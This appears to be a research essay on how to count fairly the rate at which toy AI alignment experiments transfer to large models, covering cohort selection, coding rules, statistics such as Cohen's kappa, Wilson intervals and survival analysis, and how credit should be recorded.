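Defenders of toy work can accept a low success rate and still have a good case. Suppose only 2% of toy projects succeed, each project costs 1 unit, and a success is worth 100. The expected return on a project is 0.02 × 100 = 2, twice its cost, so a funder who refused anything with a 98% chance of failure would miss a good investment. Ioannidis similarly says that a medical treatment with weak evidence may still be worth adopting if it is safe and affordable, though he adds that harms are even more uncertain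 than benefits.

Projects with a 2% chance of success are worthwhile only for someone who can try many of them. With 50 projects, the chance that all fail is 0.98^50, or 36%. With 200, it is under 2%. Both a long run of failures and ten successes are therefore weak evidence about whether toy work is worth doing.

But the sum assumes that the whole payoff belongs to the toy work. If other things, such as pretraining, would have produced nine-tenths of it anyway, each success is worth 10 to the funder and the expected return falls to 0.2, a fifth of the cost. Let V be the payoff and c the share of it that the toy work deserves. Then

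expected return = p × c × V

Because the expected return multiplies the success rate p by the share of credit c, errors in the two also multiply. Suppose the true success rate is 2% and successes are 18 times as memorable as failures. The remembered rate is then 27%. Someone who relies on that rate and also gives the toy work full credit expects a return of 27, when the correct figure is 0.2. The estimate is about 134 times too high, because forgotten failures inflate it by a factor of 13.4 and misplaced credit by a factor of 10. Correcting only the success rate lowers the estimate to 2, and correcting only the credit lowers it to 2.7. Both still exceed the cost, so a funder who fixed only one error would go ahead with a bad investment.

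Defenders can fairly answer that many toy experiments are extremely cheap. If a test on MNIST costs a hundredth of a unit, a return of 0.2 is twenty times the outlay. The payoff then has to be net of the cost of scaling up. It could also be negative. If Habryka is right that RLHF did harm by making AI more profitable, giving the Atari work more credit makes it look like a worse investment.

The share c is also easy to overestimate because large payoffs attract competitors, so toy work may deserve the least credit where the payoff is greatest. Suppose that 100 projects produce two successes. One is worth 190 but deserves only 5% of the credit, because competitors were close behind. The other is worth 10 and deserves full credit, because nobody else would have done it. The average payoff is 100 and the average credit is 52.5%, so the formula gives a return of 0.02 × 0.525 × 100 = 1.05 per project,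 just above the cost. But the two successes actually contributed 9.5 + 10 = 19.5, or about 0.2 per project.

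## How could the success rate be counted fairly?

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often toy alignment results carry over to large models. People who have counted alignment papers recorded their topics and authors, but not what became of the work.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three major machine learning conferences had accepted since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. It labeled 2,328 as AI safety papers, only nine of them from 2019. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares what companies and universities work on, using 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) describes a searchable database of nearly 4,000 papers. All three count each paper once, whether every developer uses its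 method or nobody followed it up.

Medical researchers were also slow to review their success rates. Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues (2019) knew of no systematic overview for animal research, so in *Animal to human translation* they set out to find the range of published success rates. A count for alignment looks feasible, but whoever does it has to make several choices that can change the answer, and should make them before looking at any outcomes.

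### Choosing the papers

The count needs a cohort, meaning a set of toy results chosen by a rule regardless of how they turned out. The easiest way to get one is to use a list that somebody made for another purpose before anyone knew the outcomes.

From 2016 to 2021 a donor writing as Larks published a yearly *AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, which compared organisations' research with their budgets. These posts are valuable because Larks judged each year's papers within weeks or months, before it was possible to know which would matter. They are incomplete because Larks went through the field organisation by organisation, and for prolific university groups picked out only the papers that seemed most interesting. Other readers made different choices, and the writer of the Alignment Newsletter, which summarised new research, called the 2020 review a "stark demonstration"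 of how much work the newsletter had missed.

The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, posted in December 2020, is more systematic. (TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly.) Its compilers tried to find every formal paper that organisations with a safety focus had produced since 2016, and found about 360, including work on governance and forecasting. All of these papers have now had more than five years to prove useful. The compilers also kept the papers they rejected and tagged the borderline ones, so a later researcher can check how much the inclusion rule affects the success rate.

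The choice of which papers to count matters a good deal, because the database's compilers excluded any paper that people would probably have written without worrying about transformative AI. One machine learning researcher objected in the comments that the database included AugMix, a paper by Dan Hendrycks and others, but left out a paper from the same year by the same first author that had four times as many citations. The visible difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. One of the compilers replied that both papers were borderline, and that work like this would probably exist even if nobody cared about transformative AI. The researcher agreed that similar papers would probably have come out within three years, but thought it unreasonable to require that a paper be harder to replace than that.

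The compilers' rule has a different fault when used for a success rate, because it makes credit a factor in choosing the cohort. A result that would have appeared anyway can still carry over to large models. If the cohort leaves out papers with such results, its successes will look harder to replace than the field's successes were.

The researcher also suggested adding early papers that had led to important lines of work, and the compiler liked the idea. This would improve a reading list but bias a success rate upward, because papers would be included because they succeeded, while their forgotten contemporaries were left out. The database already has this problem with blog posts, which it includes only if they became well known. A fair count should therefore use only the formal papers in the original version, since the compilers added others after reading the comments.

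The database also has only 50 technical papers from safety organisations for 2020, its last year, down from 73 for 2019. The compilers couldn't fully explain the drop, but suspected that organisations had not yet heard about all of their own researchers' recent papers. A count could stop at 2019 or check 2020 against Larks's review of that year.

Arb Research, a research consultancy, reviewed technical AI safety work from December 2024 to November 2025. It published the review, which has about 800 links, with a spreadsheet and the 3,300 candidate links it considered. Most of this work is too recent to judge, so the best use of the spreadsheet is to save a copy now and look up the outcomes in 2030.

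A fair count also needs a defined unit. The review groups papers into research agendas, and the one on sparse autoencoders and similar tools lists 44 outputs, so Anthropic's use of autoencoders in audits could count as one success or as 44. The sensible unit is a distinct method or finding, dated from the first paper to present it, with follow-up papers merged into that entry. The review's "Graveyard" of inactive agendas is a useful place to look for failures, though an agenda can also become inactive because its funding ended or a company took the work in-house.

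Lists that language models compiled recently are riskier, because a model that classifies a 2019 paper in 2026 may have been trained on text that shows whether the paper became famous. The database of nearly 4,000 papers grew from about 350 that came from Claude and existing lists, so it began with papers that were already known well enough for people to list or Claude to name. The author then collected papers that cite at least three of those 350. This step was less biased towards famous papers, because a neglected failure could qualify even if no one had cited it. However, the author says that 2020 and 2021, the years with the longest follow-up, are probably underrepresented.

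The best available cohort is probably the combined set of technical papers from Larks's reviews and the 2020 database. If there are too many to follow, the researcher should draw a random sample, because choosing "representative" papers by hand would again let memory influence which papers are counted.

### Estimating what the lists miss

Two lists of the same field allow a rough estimate of how much both have missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish, by netting a pond twice and seeing how many marked fish turn up again. If one list has n₁ toy results, the other has n₂, and m are on both, the estimated total is

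N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose, with invented figures, that Larks's list has 80 toy results, the database has 60, and 40 are in both. Larks's list then includes 40 of the database's 60 results, or two-thirds. If it also includes two-thirds of all toy results, there are 120 in total. The two sources together contain 100, so about 20 are in neither.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a paper more likely to be on the other. Both lists favour well-known organisations, so they overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate is too low.

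It also can't detect a failure that nobody published, since such a failure couldn't appear on either list. Arb Research used only public information and says its review is "off by some additional unknown factor" as a result. The same problem affects the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*'s coverage of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had stopped publishing its research by default. Apart from some blog posts, the institute's only papers in the database for 2020 had first come out as preprints several years before.

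A list of grants would include some of these failures, because a funder records a project before anyone knows the result. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found 120 conference papers that acknowledge funding from Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of this work. That count leaves out funded projects that never led to a paper, but Open Philanthropy's grant records include them. Grants don't cover experiments inside companies, though, where most attempts to scale something up take place.

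### Deciding what counts as toy and what counts as transfer

The people classifying the papers can count a result as a toy if either the system was much smaller than the best models of its year or the researchers made up an artificial task for the experiment. The year matters because the version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019 was close to the largest language models then available but would be tiny now. A numerical limit helps, such as a hundredth of the size of the largest published model that year. The artificial-task criterion covers cases such as teaching GPT-4.1 to answer arithmetic problems in capitalised Spanish. The count should report small systems and artificial tasks separately, in case results from one kind carry over more often.

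Each kind of transfer then needs its own standard of evidence.

| Kind of transfer | Evidence that is enough | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The phenomenon recurs | Tests of a large model that find the same behaviour, under a definition written beforehand | A remark that two behaviours look alike |
| The method works | A comparison of large models with and without the method | Success on a somewhat bigger model |
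| The method is adopted | A system card or technical report in which the developer describes using it on a released model | A citation, or an author who works for the developer |
| Ideas or skills carry over | An account by the later researchers of what they took from the earlier work | Shared authors |

"Large" also needs a numerical threshold. For instance, the methods from Anthropic's August 2026 study held up on somewhat larger models. A coder should record the size of those models but count the result as neither "works on large models" nor "adopted". Sparse autoencoders would count as adopted, with a note that Anthropic uses them to audit models, not to train them. The claim that frontier developers now train models on stories about well-behaved AI would not count until the developers confirm it, because it came from the organisation that proposed the idea.

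Medical researchers have found that classing each result as simply a success or a failure leaves out too much. Entwistle and colleagues followed 83 acute-injury drugs that had gone from rodent tests to clinical trials. Regulators approved three as new drugs for the condition tested. Another four were successes with caveats, and 29, such as statins, had approval for something else. The success rate is 4% if only the first group counts, 8% if the second is included, and 43% if all three are. A toy alignment method that developers use for a different purpose likewise needs its own category.

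Software can count citations, but the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* warns that they at best measure how much people discuss a paper. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* uses citations more carefully. It counts the citation steps between a laboratory paper and research on people. It assumes that a paper with no such chain has had no clinical impact, but accepts that a chain doesn't prove impact. In alignment, a missing chain doesn't show that the work had no impact either. Anthropic was using inoculation prompting before the papers on it existed, so no citation could have linked the models it was training that way to those papers.

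System cards are better evidence but far from complete. In the discussion of *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, a commenter says that frontier developers rarely share research that makes their best models more capable. RLHF made models more useful, so a toy result that succeeded in the same way today might become part of a company's training process without any public record. Coders should therefore write "no evidence of adoption found" instead of "not adopted", and treat the number of adoptions they find as a minimum.

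Asking developers which methods they have used would also help. Almost every organisation that the database's compilers wrote to replied with corrections. Developers might be less forthcoming about their training methods, but they could mark each of 60 methods as used or unused and let the researchers publish only the totals.

### Checking that two people would agree

A count that rests on one person's judgement is hard to trust. After Comroe and Dripps judged which research had been essential to medical advances, Grant and colleagues concluded that their work was "not repeatable, reliable, or valid", according to *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*

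At least two people should therefore code every paper independently and publish how often they agreed before they discussed their differences. The plain percentage of agreement is misleading when successes are rare. Suppose two coders each mark three of 60 papers as adopted, but only one paper is on both of their lists. They disagree about four papers and agree about 56, which is 93%. But two people who each picked three papers at random would agree about 90.5% of the time, since nearly every paper would get a no from both. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

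κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.933 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. These coders agree about failures but hardly at all about successes, which determine the success rate.

Ideally, the coders who decide whether a paper is a toy wouldn't know what became of it. This is easy to arrange for obscure papers but impossible for the Atari paper, and people who know an outcome can't reliably set it aside. Writing the rules first limits the resulting bias. Coders could also start with the least known papers and settle their disputes on those before they reach the famous ones.

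The work is tedious but feasible. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry in its review. At that pace, two people could each code all 200 papers in about 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work.

### Recording credit in a separate column

Coders should record adoption and credit in separate columns because either can occur without the other. For each transfer, they would note the date of the toy result, the date of the first known use, any parallel work, and what the later researchers have said about their sources. They could then grade the case for credit as strong, moderate or weak. Inoculation prompting would count as adopted, with weak credit for the published papers, whereas a single column would misclassify it as either a success or a failure.

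The database's compilers needed a single number, so they divided the credit for each paper equally among the organisations that had contributed to it, and acknowledged that this was unrealistic. An equal split is a convention, as is a Shapley value, and here a grade with stated reasons is more useful than a fraction.

The coders should also note whether any of the original researchers worked for a frontier developer. Among the 101 medical promises from 1979 to 1983, industry support was associated with about a threefold increase in testing on people, according to Ioannidis. If toy results from frontier developers account for most of the adoptions, the average rate is a poor guide to an outsider's chances with the same idea.

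### Papers that have not had their chance

If no developer has adopted a toy result from last spring, it's too early to call it a failure. Including such results in the denominator unfairly lowers the success rate, and a fast-growing field has many recent papers. The conference count was nine safety papers for 2019 and 999 for 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come.

The simplest remedy is a fixed follow-up period. The researcher picks a length, say five years, leaves out every paper younger than that, and checks whether developers adopted each remaining result within five years of publication. An adoption in the sixth year doesn't count, because the newer papers haven't had a sixth year.

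The length of the period can determine the result. The Atari paper appeared in mid-2017 and InstructGPT in early 2022, so a four-year limit would count the field's most famous success as a failure. Medicine needs a much longer period. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites a median of 24 years from a basic discovery to the first highly cited study in people, among discoveries that got that far. Ineichen and colleagues allowed at least ten years for therapies first tested in animals. For alignment, five years is defensible but arbitrary, and whoever does the count has to set the period before looking at the outcomes.

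Time should be counted from when a paper first appears. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* changes a preprint's date when a journal publishes it, so it lists a paper on decision theory under 2020 even though the paper had been public since at least 2017. The date of adoption is also uncertain. Anthropic, for example, disclosed its use of inoculation prompting about six months after it released the first models trained that way.

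A fixed period throws away what the younger papers can tell us. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who join a study at different times, keeps it. Each paper counts for as long as anyone has been able to watch it. For each year after publication, the researcher takes the number of papers still under observation and not yet adopted, n, and the number of those that developers adopt during the year, d. The share still unadopted after t years is

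S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

and the share adopted is 1 − S(t). A paper that is two years old contributes to the first two terms and then drops out, without counting as a failure.

The calculation assumes that newer papers have the same prospects as older ones had at the same age. That's doubtful in alignment, because researchers in 2025 could test an idea directly on a commercial language model, which nobody could do in 2017, so newer results may reach production sooner. A fair count would show each period's papers separately as well as together.

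### One cohort, three success rates

Suppose coders have followed 60 toy papers, using a five-year follow-up period (all figures here are invented). Developers adopted three of the results. Another nine were tested at scale but not adopted, 30 were never tested at scale, and 18 are too recent to judge.

| Calculation | Rate | 95% interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 60 | 5% | 1.7% to 13.7% | What share of everything on the list have developers adopted so far? |
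| 3 of 42 | 7% | 2.5% to 19.0% | What share do developers adopt within five years? |
| 3 of 12 | 25% | 8.9% to 53.2% | When somebody tests a result at scale, how often does a developer adopt it? |

The right rate depends on the decision. For a funder considering new toy projects, it is 3 of 42. For a developer deciding whether to pay for a large trial, 3 of 12 is closer, though those 12 presumably got their trials because they looked promising. The 3 of 60 is mainly useful for checking the arithmetic, since it will change as the 18 recent papers age.

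The intervals use a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of papers and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 of 60, the first two terms add up to 0.082, the part after the ± sign is 0.064, and the divisor is 1.064. The limits are therefore 0.018/1.064 and 0.146/1.064, or 1.7% and 13.7%. The formula taught in most introductory courses, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), would give −0.5% to 10.5%. Wilson's formula avoids negative limits, which are impossible for a success rate.

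The 7% in the middle row is the product of two rates. Of the 42 older results, 12 (29%) were tested at scale, and developers adopted 3 of those (25%). The overall rate is low mostly because nobody tested the other 30 at scale. If somebody had, developers might have adopted none of them or all of them, so the rate could have been anywhere from 7% to 79%. Reading the 7% as the share of toy ideas that are any good assumes that all 30 would have failed.

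For the survival calculation, suppose the 18 recent papers have each had exactly two years, and that the three adoptions came in the second, third and fifth years after publication. In the second year, developers adopted one of 60 results. The 18 recent papers then drop out, which leaves 41. One of those 41 succeeded in the third year, and one of the remaining 40 in the fifth. The share still unadopted is

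59/60 × 40/41 × 39/40 = 0.935

so about 6.5% of results reach adoption within five years. This is slightly below the 7% from the fixed period, because the recent papers add two years in which none of them succeeded.

With so few successes, a single coding decision can noticeably change the success rate. The next table shows what happens if the coders move one paper between "tested" and "adopted".

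| Denominator | 2 adopted | 3 adopted | 4 adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3% (0.9% to 11.4%) | 5% (1.7% to 13.7%) | 7% (2.6% to 15.9%) |
| 42 | 5% (1.3% to 15.8%) | 7% (2.5% to 19.0%) | 10% (3.8% to 22.1%) |
| 12 | 17% (4.7% to 44.8%) | 25% (8.9% to 53.2%) | 33% (13.8% to 60.9%) |

Reasonable people can disagree about whether auditing counts as adoption, and the rates they report would differ by a third. The published count should list every success and every borderline case, so readers can redo it with their own rules.

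The intervals are also too narrow. They are calculated as if the 60 papers were independent, but if all three successes came from one group of researchers, those successes are closer to one than to three. The intervals also don't account for toy experiments that nobody published or adopted. If there were another 42 of these, the middle rate would be 3 of 84, or 3.6%.

A rate of 7% is also hard to interpret without a comparison, because alignment research that uses large models and natural tasks may do no better. The same coders should therefore follow a second cohort of papers of that kind from the same years. Each group would need about 290 papers to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 7% from one of 14% at the usual 5% significance threshold. The whole 2020 database has only about 360 papers from safety organisations, and many of those aren't technical. A first count could show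 whether toy results succeed about one time in 20 or one time in two, but it probably couldn't show whether they do better or worse than other alignment research.

### What zero successes can show

Suppose that the coders find no adoptions at all. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If it is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results:

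p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if none of n papers succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Zero successes in 42 papers are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, which is also the observed rate when three of the 42 succeed. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 papers with no successes.

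The rule slightly overstates the limit when n is small. With 12 papers it gives 25%, while the exact figure is 22%. More importantly, n must include only results that had a real chance to succeed, so a count of whether methods work at scale should leave out methods that were never tested at scale. The side-effect penalties from the gridworlds have apparently never had a serious test on a frontier model, so they count as zero successes in zero attempts, and the rule gives no limit.

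### What to disclose when citing a success story

Most people who defend toy work with an example won't have a cohort to hand, and nobody should expect them to build one for a paragraph in an introduction. They can still tell readers how much the example is worth. A fair citation would state:

- which kind of transfer took place (the phenomenon recurred, the method worked, a developer adopted it, or only ideas and skills carried over), and which document shows it;
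- the dates of the toy result and of its first known use in a large model;
- what else changed in between, such as better pretraining, and which parts of the final method came from elsewhere;
- who was working on the same idea at the time, and how much later it would probably have arrived without the toy result;
- how the author came to choose this example, and which comparable toy results from the same years went nowhere;
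- any failed attempts to carry over the same result, including unpublished ones the author knows about;
- whether the author worked on it.
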